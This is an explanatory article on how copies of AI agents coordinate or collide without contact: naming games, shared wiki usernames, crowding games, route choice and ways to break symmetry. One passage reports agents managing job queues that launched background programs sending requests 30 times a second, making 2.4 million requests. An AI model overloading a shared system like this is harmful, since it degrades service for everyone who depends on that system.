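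A model may instead have a stock answer to matching problems. Its training data probably includes discussions of Schelling's examples and of how to solve similar problems. If so, a description of a matching game could prompt "choose 1" as directly as the plain question prompts 7, and copies would share this habit too. This would explain why the answers change with the reward but hardly depend on who the partner is. It would also explain why models did badly with the light in Cat and Dog, which has no stock answer. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. A test could use made-up labels that never appeared in the training data and check whether copies still match more often when matching is rewarded.

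Newer models are better at matching, but how they do it is no clearer. Sinishaw and colleagues scored their two-player games on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven games, including the coordination game. The experiment had no control version in which a match earned nothing, so it can't show how much of the score came from default similarity.

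In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem. They gave a model the rules of a cooperative game and asked it to write a program that would play well with partners written by someone else. Six copies did this in separate sessions and could not see each other's work. The researchers then compared how each program scored with itself and with programs from the other sessions. One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which cooks share a kitchen. On one layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 points with themselves and 137 with the others. Agents trained the usual way, by playing with copies of themselves, averaged 154 with those copies and −55 with agents from other training runs.

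Memory of the game is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six kitchen layouts. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. The gap was wider on a layout where the cooks must settle on a convention while playing. There, a program paired with itself scored 214 points, while programs from different sessions scored 177.

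These results are much better than those Hayler and colleagues got from programs by older models, but the models aren't the only difference. Hayler's models wrote each program in one go, while Chirra's could run theirs, see how they scored and revise them. Chirra and colleagues also asked every copy to write for unfamiliar partners. They had no comparison group that was free to ignore such partners, so it is hard to say how much of the compatibility was deliberate and how much would have happened anyway.

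## Larger groups and shared naming conventions

The agreement rate applies to two agents, but developers often run dozens or hundreds of copies at once. Adding copies can make coordination harder or easier, depending on how many have to match.

### When all must match and when one match is enough

Take a question to which a model gives its favorite answer 90% of the time. Copies without contact draw their answers separately, so the probabilities multiply. Two copies both give the favorite 81% of the time, ten copies all give it 35% of the time, and thirty copies all give it only 4% of the time. Counting every possible answer, the chance that *n* copies all agree is

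Σᵣ *p*ᵣⁿ

which is the agreement rate when *n* is 2. It falls with each added copy unless the model always gives the same answer. In Anthropic's game-building swarm, 18 of 30 agents chose one branch name. If 60% were the true rate for that name, thirty copies would all choose it about once in 4.5 million runs.

Many tasks need only one match. A copy that wants to find another copy's notes, for instance, has to guess a file name that at least one other copy used. If each of *h* possible partners uses that name with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ʰ. The chance that at least one uses it is therefore

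1 − (1 − *p*)ʰ

With *p* at 10%, one partner gives a 10% chance of a match, ten partners give 65% and thirty give 96%.

Some pair in the group is even more likely to match by accident, because thirty agents form 435 pairs. If each agent picked at random from 100 equally likely names, the agreement rate for any given pair would be 1%, but at least two of the thirty would share a name more than 99% of the time. A repeated name in a large swarm is therefore weak evidence of a strong default, unless we also know how many agents there were and how many used it.

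### Mixing two models

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of a model a shared wiki (a website that its users can edit) with no search function and no list of pages. A copy could open a page only by typing its exact title. The copies were answering questions about the share of workers in construction in various US states, and the prompt neither suggested titles nor mentioned that the other users were copies. In the first round, before any copy had read a page, they chose these titles, each after the name of the state:

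| Title | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| construction occupation share | 51% | 0% |
| construction share | 12% | 0% |
| Construction Share | 12% | 24% |
| Construction Employment Share | 4% | 76% |
| Ten other titles | 21% | 0% |

These shares give an agreement rate of 0.30 for two Qwen copies and 0.64 for two Gemma copies, but only 0.054 for one copy of each. Capitalization matters on this wiki, but it isn't the main obstacle, since merging the two spellings of "construction share" would raise the mixed pair's rate only to about 0.08.

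The table also shows why *p* in the earlier formula has to be the probability of the title a copy actually chose. Using Qwen's average of 0.30 would give a Qwen copy with eight Qwen partners a 94% chance of a match, but the true figure is about 70%. A copy that chose the favorite title is almost certain to find a match among eight partners, while a copy that chose one of the ten rare titles probably won't.

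Now put both models in one large swarm, with Gemma making up a share *x* of the copies. Two copies picked at random are both Qwen with probability (1 − *x*)², both Gemma with probability *x*², and one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). Their chance of choosing the same title is

*f*(*x*) = 0.30(1 − *x*)² + 0.64*x*² + 0.054 × 2*x*(1 − *x*)

One might have expected the weighted average of the two models, 0.30(1 − *x*) + 0.64*x*. Subtracting *f*(*x*) from that average leaves a shortfall of

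*x*(1 − *x*)(0.30 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.054)

In an even mix, two random copies match 26% of the time, when the average of the two models is 47%.

The shortfall can't be negative for any two models. If one model gives title *t* a share of *q*ₜ and the other gives it *g*ₜ, the last bracket is

Σ*q*ₜ² + Σ*g*ₜ² − 2Σ*q*ₜ*g*ₜ = Σ(*q*ₜ − *g*ₜ)²

which is a sum of squares. It is zero only if both models give every title the same share. Mixing models with different favorites therefore always lowers matching below the weighted average, and it can lower it further than that. Gemma copies match each other more than twice as often as Qwen copies do, but a mix matches less often than Qwen alone until Gemma makes up about 59% of the swarm.

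Using different models instead of copies reduced matching less on Ballestero and colleagues' open questions, where different models still matched more than half as often as copies did. Spelling differences didn't count as mismatches there, and there are probably fewer plausible answers to a question about a city or a color than there are plausible page titles.

### Where independence ends

Tan and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to predict how often copies in larger groups would find and use each other's notes, based on tests with only two copies. For groups of 4, 8 and 16, the predictions were off by a median of 1 to 2 percentage points. The copies in these groups behaved much as they did in pairs, and larger groups just had more chances to match.

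With 64 and 128 copies, the median error rose to 7 points, and most models found and used notes more often than predicted. The reasons differed by model, but one was *precedent*, meaning the earlier choices of others that an agent can see. Tan and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In a large group, a copy may open a page that already holds dozens of notes, and some models acted differently after reading such a page.

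Following precedent is a form of contact. It lets an agent match the others by copying what it sees, even if it shares none of their defaults.

### The naming game

Researchers study how precedent grows into a shared name with the *naming game*, which earlier work had run as a computer model and with human volunteers. In the version for language models, every agent starts with an empty record, and the game goes as follows:

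1. The program picks two agents from the group at random.
2. Each agent receives the list of allowed names, shuffled separately for each agent, and the record of its own last few interactions.
3. Each picks a name without seeing the other's pick.
4. If the names match, both gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
5. Each agent's record gains an entry with both names and the result, and loses its oldest entry once it is full.
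6. The program picks another pair.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 copies, using ten letters of the alphabet as the names and records that held up to five interactions each. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompting each model to predict a player's next choice, which the program then played. They didn't tell the model that the player belonged to a group, and players earned points only for matching their current partner.

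If 24 copies each chose one of ten letters independently and with equal probability, the chance of them all choosing the same letter would be 1 in 10²³. In the naming game, every model's groups came to use a single letter. Three of the four models got there by population round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. A population round is a batch of interactions that grows with the size of the group. Measured in these rounds, groups of up to 200 agents reached consensus at about the same speed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

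Agents settle on a shared name by responding to their record of past matches and mismatches. They kept their name 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. These figures are for Llama 3.1 with two names to choose from, and the other models behaved similarly. Several letters are about equally popular at first. Then one pulls ahead, partly by luck, and agents encounter it more and more often until they all use it.

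### Which name wins

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others. If only luck decided the winner, they would win equally often. A model's initial preference can explain some cases. Groups that could choose from the whole alphabet always settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred. But when the choice was limited to ten letters that didn't include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no detectable preference in their first choices, and their groups still favored certain letters.

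Ashery and colleagues traced this *collective bias* in a smaller game where Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M. The agents picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first-turn trials and 48.7% of the time on the second turn, both compatible with an even split. By the third turn, they picked M 56.3% of the time because they had begun to treat mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became more common, agents met it more often, and most groups ended up using it.

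A test of one agent with an empty record would have missed this. With 10,000 trials, such a test can't rule out a first-turn preference of about one percentage point. But a hidden preference for M would be an odd explanation here, because the agents slightly favored Q on the second turn.

Some conventions were also much easier to dislodge than others. The researchers added agents that always played the unused name and looked for the smallest number that would convert the whole group. In one Llama 3 case, a single agent was enough, or 2% of the 48-member group. In one Llama 2 case, it took 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started with their less favored name switched to the other without any added agents.

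### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how collective bias changes with group size. Running thousands of real agents would have cost too much, so they recorded the probabilities that a model gives to two words for every possible state of an agent's record. Simulated agents then drew their words from those probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, and checked the method against games between real agents.

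In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". With "her" and "his", all four models started from nearly the same position, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

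As groups grew, one of the two words won more often, until it won every time the group reached consensus. This happened at sizes ranging from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". This is probably because chance early matches, which can decide the winner in a small group, largely cancel out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their records decides the result. There were a few exceptions, such as large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", which didn't always converge.

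If two groups of the same model are both above the critical size, they should agree with each other even if they never come into contact, because each is bound to end up at the same word. Agents within a group agree because they have seen each other's choices, but the agreement between the groups comes from shared weights. The same is true when two separate copies name the same city, though here nobody could have predicted the word by asking one copy.

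*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether such a word is still a convention. One of its criteria is that a norm could have turned out differently, so that repeated runs under the same conditions produce different results. The letters in Ashery's games meet this criterion only weakly, because of the collective bias, and a word that wins every time doesn't meet it at all.

### Who meets whom

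In all these games, any agent could meet any other. Real agents more often deal with a few regular partners, and a group connected this way may never settle on one name. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on fixed networks where each agent could play only with its three neighbors. They tested eight networks with three record lengths (two, five or ten interactions) and ran each combination 18 times.

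Four of the networks were well mixed, with short paths between any two agents. The other four had tight clusters or depended on a few agents to connect the rest, and more competing names persisted in these. A longer record slowed the well-mixed networks. It made the clustered ones settle faster, but into a stable split, with different names in different parts of the network. Agents that connected two clusters did worst, presumably because their neighbors on either side used different names.

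Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under one, an agent repeats whatever has earned it the most points. Under the other, known as *fictitious play*, it assumes that the next partner will behave like recent ones. If a fraction *b* of the partners in its record chose a name, the expected score for choosing that name is

100*b* − 50(1 − *b*)

A name used by three of the last five partners is worth 40 points, and a name used by one of them is worth −20. Fictitious play described the agents' choices well. This is simpler than finding a focal point, which requires reasoning about an unseen partner, because the agent only has to count the names its recent partners used.

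### Following a visible majority

In the naming game, each agent sees a handful of past partners and earns a reward for matching. Physicists at Konstanz, Vienna and Rome ran an experiment that removed the reward and showed each agent the whole group. News reports in August 2026 described it as 1,000 AI agents agreeing without instructions. The experiment appears in *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), explains the method in detail.

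Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The program picks one agent, shows it a list of all the others with their current options, and asks it to choose again. It repeats this until each agent has had about ten turns. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that the agents have no memory of earlier rounds and that the prompts never tell them to follow the majority.

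Let *m* be the lead of the first option, meaning the number of agents that hold it minus the number that hold the other, divided by the size of the group. When 50 agents split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. For nine of the ten models whose curves the earlier version shows, the chance that an agent chose the first option followed

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the paper calls the majority force, differs between models. When *β* is 0, the agent tosses a coin. With a 30 to 20 split, an agent joins the larger side 60% of the time if *β* is 1, and 82% of the time if *β* is 3.75.

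At a value of 1, an agent in a nearly even group joins the larger side about as often as that side's share of the group, so the lead tends to stay the same. The lead shrinks when the value is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

Complete agreement takes a stronger force. Even when the whole group holds one option, an agent asked to choose again picks the other with a probability of roughly *e*⁻²ᵝ, so a group of *N* agents has about *Ne*⁻²ᵝ dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if *β* is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required force therefore rises with group size, but for most models the actual force fell as the list of other agents grew longer. Above the critical size at which the two are equal, the time to reach consensus grows exponentially.

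| Model | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 |

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. There is less evidence for the largest groups. The earlier version reports only one GPT-4 Turbo simulation with 1,000 agents, and its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from measuring *β* at that size. All these models are now old, and more capable ones generally had larger critical sizes, so current models may well reach agreement in larger groups.

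The phrase "beyond human scale" refers to the number of stable relationships a person can maintain, which the paper puts at about 200. The comparison is loose because the agents only had to read a list, not maintain relationships. A crowd of several thousand people could probably agree on A or B too if everyone could see a running tally. As Öz points out, the experiment doesn't show that the agents understood one another or meant to cooperate.

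The limit on group size may also be specific to this design. Naming-game groups of 200 reached consensus about as quickly as groups of 24. Each agent in that game sees five past interactions regardless of group size, whereas here the list grows with every added member. The naming game also gives agents a reason to match, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

### Names in open-ended settings

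Outside such games, agents can invent any name and are not rewarded for matching. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on. Adoption was associated with exposure to a name and was highest near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often.

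*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives two examples from a separate report on simulated worlds. In one world, agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, "the ledger remembers" came to mean that an agent's past actions would count against it. Each expression began with one agent and spread to others, who soon used it without explaining it.

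These are cases of precedent. If agents reached such names separately, through shared weights, a name should appear in many places at once and be no more common near its coiner. Follow-up experiments by Price and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Agents had to refer to objects with no distinguishing features, and independent populations settled on different labels. Copies with a strong default would have settled on the same one. This is consistent with the finding that large groups become predictable, because the agents in that study had only two words to choose from, and some pairs of words needed thousands of agents before the outcome was certain.

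The names that agents give themselves are a harder case, because they look like the result of a shared default. In June 2026, thousands of agents undergoing timed tests by OpenAI began leaving notes on a small public wiki, which prompted each of them for a username. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 1,201 of these usernames in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Most were strings of capitalised pieces, such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". Together they contained 4,128 pieces, of which only 256 were distinct. "Agent" appeared in 295 names, "Research" in 272 and "Helper" in 168.

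Newcomers could see the usernames of recent visitors, and their own names reflected what they saw, so the agents called "ResearchHelper" did not necessarily each come up with the name independently. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used "Scout" too. The thirty names before those had much less influence. The common choices also changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June.

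A simple simulation reproduced most of this. Each simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying one from the last thirty names, and otherwise it invents a new one. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the real wiki, and its most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 on the wiki.

A good fit doesn't prove that every agent was copying. The wiki's records show what an agent could have read, but not what it did read. Agents that arrived together often had the same task, so two of them might have put "OECD" in their names because both were looking up OECD statistics. Copying also can't explain where the first "Helper" came from. It may well have been a default that later agents copied.

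The agents' choice of wording gives a better way to separate habit from copying. For 17 pairs of interchangeable forms, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia compared what each agent wrote with what was already on the page. One pair was "R4" and "#4", two labels that agents had coined for the fourth round of a test. Another was "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed". If a fraction *ρ* of the earlier uses had form A, the chance that a newcomer also wrote A was about

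*P*(A) = *μ*A + (1 − *μ*A − *μ*B)*ρ*

Here *μ*A is the chance of writing A when only B is on the page, and *μ*B is the chance of writing B when only A is. Both measure habit, while the coefficient of *ρ* measures how strongly an agent follows precedent. That coefficient averaged 0.91 for names coined on the wiki and 0.72 for typography, where a model has habits of its own. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time.

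## When identical agents need to choose differently

Some tasks fail if the agents all do the same thing. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives an example with two robots and two charging bays. Each bay has room for one robot, and each robot has to pick a bay without knowing the other's choice. If identical robots start midway between the bays, any fixed rule they share will always lead them to pick the same bay.

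Two identical robots that need to go to different bays are playing a divergence game. With two bays, they would succeed half the time by tossing coins. With 100 bays, choosing evenly at random would keep them apart 99% of the time, while following a fixed rule would still make them collide every time.

Even random choice is also the best that two copies with the same context can do without contact. If both give option *r* the probability *p*ᵣ, their agreement rate is

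Σᵣ *p*ᵣ² = 1/*n* + Σᵣ (*p*ᵣ − 1/*n*)²

The last sum is never negative, so the robots match at least 1/*n* of the time. This holds for any model, shared prompt or temperature. To match less often, the robots need some difference between them and a rule for using it, such as "robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right".

Making the same choice can also lead to worse results when the agents don't visibly get in each other's way. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm can hire a quarter of the applicants, and its agent can focus on either their CVs or their reference letters, which are equally informative. If both agents read the same documents, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If they read different ones, 73% are, because a good applicant with a weak CV gets a second chance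 at the other firm and both firms can set a higher standard.

### When a difference pays

In the third arm of their experiment, Ballestero and colleagues rewarded a model only if its answer differed from another model's. The reward lowered agreement between copies from 58% to 27%, and between people from 14% to 4%. Copies trying to differ still matched about twice as often as people who had no reason to differ.

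| | Agreement, plain question | Agreement, difference pays | Different answers among 50, difference pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 0.04 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.12 | 18.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.26 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.39 | 7.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.7 |

Gemma3-27B was the only model whose copies didn't agree less when matching answers lost them the reward. It usually gave the same one or two answers all 50 times.

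Models that reason before answering did better. In averages calculated from the paper's figures, copies of the ten reasoning models matched 17% of the time, while copies of the other six matched 44% of the time, or 34% if Gemma is excluded. The two groups differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Even so, the reasoning changed much more than the answers. The share of texts that discussed a suitable strategy, usually choosing something obscure, rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement fell by only 31. One likely reason is that copies have similar ideas of what is obscure. Two copies that reject Paris and Tokyo as too obvious may still choose the same small town.

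Ballestero and colleagues then checked whether the models knew too few answers. They told 14 models to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then pick one from the list at random. The models easily wrote long lists. Copies that followed this procedure matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the main experiment. That is a large improvement, but even if two copies wrote the same list of 100 answers, random picks would match only 1% of the time.

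Agreement fell further, to 4%, when one copy drew its answer from a list and the other answered the original prompt. Part of this drop must come from the copies following different procedures, since two copies that both drew from lists matched three times as often.

Other changes helped less or had drawbacks. At each model's highest temperature, copies agreed less often than at the default, but still more often than people did. The higher temperature also made copies worse at matching when matching was rewarded. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points, though the model wrote more about randomising. Personas didn't bring copies up to people's level here either. Pairing different models worked better, with 8% agreement.

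### Taking different targets

A single round, as in these questions or the games of Sinishaw and colleagues that call for distinct roles, gives copies no chance to recover from a collision. They might do better with several tries. Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Scene* (2026) with two copies of a Qwen model that had to collect eight colored balls within ten steps. At each step, both copies chose a ball at the same time. They collected both balls if their choices differed and nothing if they chose the same one. They couldn't exchange messages but could see each other's past choices.

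At temperature 0, the copies never finished. Both reasoned from the same scene, chose the same ball and collided, then changed their minds in the same way and collided again. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because an agent that knows it is the leader still has to decide whether leaders take the red ball or the blue one.

The task is easy for agents that choose at random. With eight balls left, two uniformly random choices differ with probability 7/8. The probability falls to 5/6 with six balls left, then to 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is the product of these, or 27%. But the agents have six spare steps, which would raise their chance of finishing to about 98%. Copies with labels and an ordinary reasoning prompt succeeded only 41% of the time at temperature 0.7, averaged over this task and two similar ones.

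Asking each copy to predict the other's choice and respond to it raised success to 73%, even though the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. If both copies predict "red" and avoid it, both predictions are wrong, and the copies may well both choose blue instead. In another version, where the agents had to choose the same target, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but success fell from 97% without predictions to 87% with them.

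Yuan and colleagues got much better results with a prompt that gave the labels a use. It told each agent to work out whether the targets needed dividing or sharing. If they needed dividing, the agent put them in an order that its partner could also derive, such as alphabetical order, and took the share that went with its label. At temperature 0, success with this prompt was:

| Labels | Must take different targets | Must take the same target |
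|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 100% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% |

To divide the targets, the agents need both labels and a rule that connects each label to an action. Labels had not helped without the prompt, and the prompt alone helped very little.

### Crowding

With more agents, the problem is often preventing too many of them from using the same resource at once. The classic example is the El Farol problem, which W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. A bar is worth visiting only if it isn't too crowded, and everyone must decide separately whether to go. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is too crowded.

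In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (February 2026), Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents chose each round whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. Each experiment lasted 30 to 100 rounds. An agent gained a point if it went and the bar was within capacity, or if it stayed away and the bar was over capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents sent no messages but saw recent attendance figures.

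With four agents and room for two, larger models overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to go, they would overfill it in 31.25% of rounds, because three or four agents would go in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes. The comparison by size is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned to the agents. Because of those prompts, many of the agents were not exact copies.

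Mori and Johnson blame the overcrowding on agents that reason alike and therefore move together. Suppose each of *N* agents goes with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of attendance is then

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance by 30% with four agents and makes it almost 11 times as large with 100. A weak correlation that is hardly noticeable in a small test could therefore cause serious trouble in a large group.

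But the overcrowding in this experiment doesn't prove that the agents' choices were correlated. Four independent agents that each went 75% of the time would overfill the bar in 74% of rounds. In a version with room for one, three agents with an "optimist" prompt overfilled it in 89% of rounds, yet their choices were almost uncorrelated by the paper's measure. They may just have gone too often. That is also a shared habit, but fixing it would require making each agent less likely to go, not just making their choices more independent.

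A study from September 2026 has much clearer evidence of agents moving together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80*n*/*N*

minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and coin tosses would give an average of 60.8. Each agent saw its own roads and travel times for the past five days, along with a public broadcast in three of the four conditions. The researchers ran each condition ten times for 60 rounds.

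| Broadcast | Average trip | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Almost everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | Smaller swings between the roads |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 min | Close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 min | About 96% stayed on one road |

Without a broadcast, a small imbalance was enough to set off the swings. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other. The next day, all 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. The agents hadn't communicated, but most had just had the same experience and responded in the same way.

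With the warning, the agents avoided the emptier road because they expected others to take it, so it stayed uncrowded. When the split was 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone, so the crowding was not a Nash equilibrium. The agents hardly ever switched, even in runs extended to 100 rounds.

People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play in 12 groups of 20, half with the travel times and half with the tip and the warning. Both sets averaged about 62 minutes, while groups of 20 agents averaged 73 and 96. People's choices also varied far more than the agents'. Among the 120 people who saw the warning, 9 took the recommended road at least 90% of the time and 11 took it less than 10% of the time. Of 100 agents, 98 took it less than 10% of the time. This variety may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment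 doesn't test that. The comparison is also imperfect because people earned a bonus for short trips and played at a different time.

Another 240 people shared the roads with agents. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The average for the whole group was 71 minutes.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini cut the average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behavior.

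Anthropic reports a more extreme case of crowding. It asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the agents being alike. An agent that asks more often probably gets more jobs accepted, whatever the others do, so a mixed group might have flooded the system too. Anthropic doesn't report a run with different models or say how many agents took part.

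### What breaks the symmetry

A random number works well if each agent gets its own. Suppose 30 agents each add a random six-digit number to the name of a git branch. Each of the 435 pairs has a one in a million chance of getting the same number, so the chance of any collision is about 0.04%.

The random number should come from a program, because models are poor at choosing evenly. It should also affect the final choice. A higher temperature varies the wording of an agent's reasoning, but the reasoning can still lead to the same action. Mori and Johnson found that having a program reverse the final decision 15% of the time kept choices more random than a temperature of 0.7 did.

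A number that all the copies can see doesn't help them choose differently, because they may all use it in the same way. *The Same Dice* reports a test that Artificial Wasteland, a small project, ran itself in November 2026. Forty copies of a Claude model each tried to give a number from 1 to 100 that few others would give, and 18 said 60 because they had worked it out from the same session identifier. When each copy had a private token instead, 40 copies gave 32 different numbers, close to the 33 expected from random choice.

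Random numbers work less well when there are few options, but agents can try again if collisions do little harm. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents in a ring choose between two colors and try to differ from their neighbors. One of the simple programs it uses for comparison has a 30% chance of updating its color. Two matching neighbors that always switch will match forever, but if each switches 30% of the time, there is a 42% chance that exactly one switches, which ends their conflict.

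Assigned roles can prevent collisions altogether if they specify actions. An agent told "you write the login page" doesn't have to guess what to do, while "You are the senior engineer" has the same weakness as "Leader". Someone still has to divide the work in advance, though. A rule like the one Yuan and colleagues used removes that need, but it depends on agents deriving the same division. When their two agents saw the targets in different orders, success on tasks that mixed both kinds of target fell from 99% to between 81% and 83%.

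Agents that can communicate may also divide the work themselves. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum where they could coordinate, and they came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. But the forum agents had more freedom to choose where to look, and about half of their flaws were outside the main directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so the forum didn't clearly make the agents more efficient.

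Anthropic suggests a forum for problems like the job queue too, so that agents can agree on a protocol, such as a limit on how often each agent can send a request. Anthropic expects the results to depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates. An agent that gains by sending requests more often has a reason to break the agreement.

Giving agents different information can also make them choose differently, even when they need to choose the same thing. Yuan and colleagues showed two agents the same targets in opposite orders. With the ordinary reasoning prompt, success at taking different targets rose from 41% to 95%, while success at taking the same target fell from 97% to zero. Each agent tended to choose the target listed first in its own order.

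On the roads, Ezaki and colleagues shortened trips by sending different broadcasts to different agents. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent received the travel times and 95 minutes when every agent received the tip and the warning. When 5 agents received the warning and the other 15 received the travel times, the average fell to 65 minutes. The agents that saw the travel times tended to choose the emptier road and those that saw the warning tended to avoid it, so their mistakes partly canceled out.

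Using different models has less consistent effects. It reduced agreement from 27% to 8% on the questions where the agents benefited from answering differently. But when Yuan and colleagues replaced one of their two Qwen agents with a Gemma agent, the pair's success rate at taking different targets rose only from 41% to 53%. Changing how one copy of the same model reasoned could help more. Two copies that both predicted their partner's choice succeeded 73% of the time. When only one copy predicted, the pair succeeded 74% or 97% of the time, depending on which copy had which label.

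There is also a theoretical reason to expect small differences to be insufficient. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that agents that start out identical in a symmetric divergence game, and adjust their strategies step by step as they learn, stay identical. They end up choosing at random with the same probabilities, even though they would earn more by taking different roles. Differences in design help them take different roles only when those differences exceed a certain threshold.

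In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) describes an experiment in which seven small models repeatedly competed for a shared resource. Diversity and learning from rewards increased overload when the resource had room for fewer than about half of the models, but reduced overload when it had room for more.

This is weaker evidence against mixing models than it may seem. The result for the "identical" agents that did best under scarcity came from a calculation, not from running a model. The calculation assumed that each agent independently tried to use the resource with exactly the right probability, such as 2/7 when there was room for two. In another calculation, identical agents that learned from rewards did worst of all when the resource was scarce. The result therefore supports well-calibrated random choice more than it supports using copies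 of one model.

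## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma between copies

The tendency to choose alike, which hurts copies in a divergence game, could help them in a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), two copies that are certain to match would get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so both would prefer to cooperate. But defecting is still each copy's dominant action, and people have disagreed for decades about whether such copies should cooperate.

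The dispute is about a single round with no contact, since repeated play gives players other reasons to cooperate.

### Superrationality

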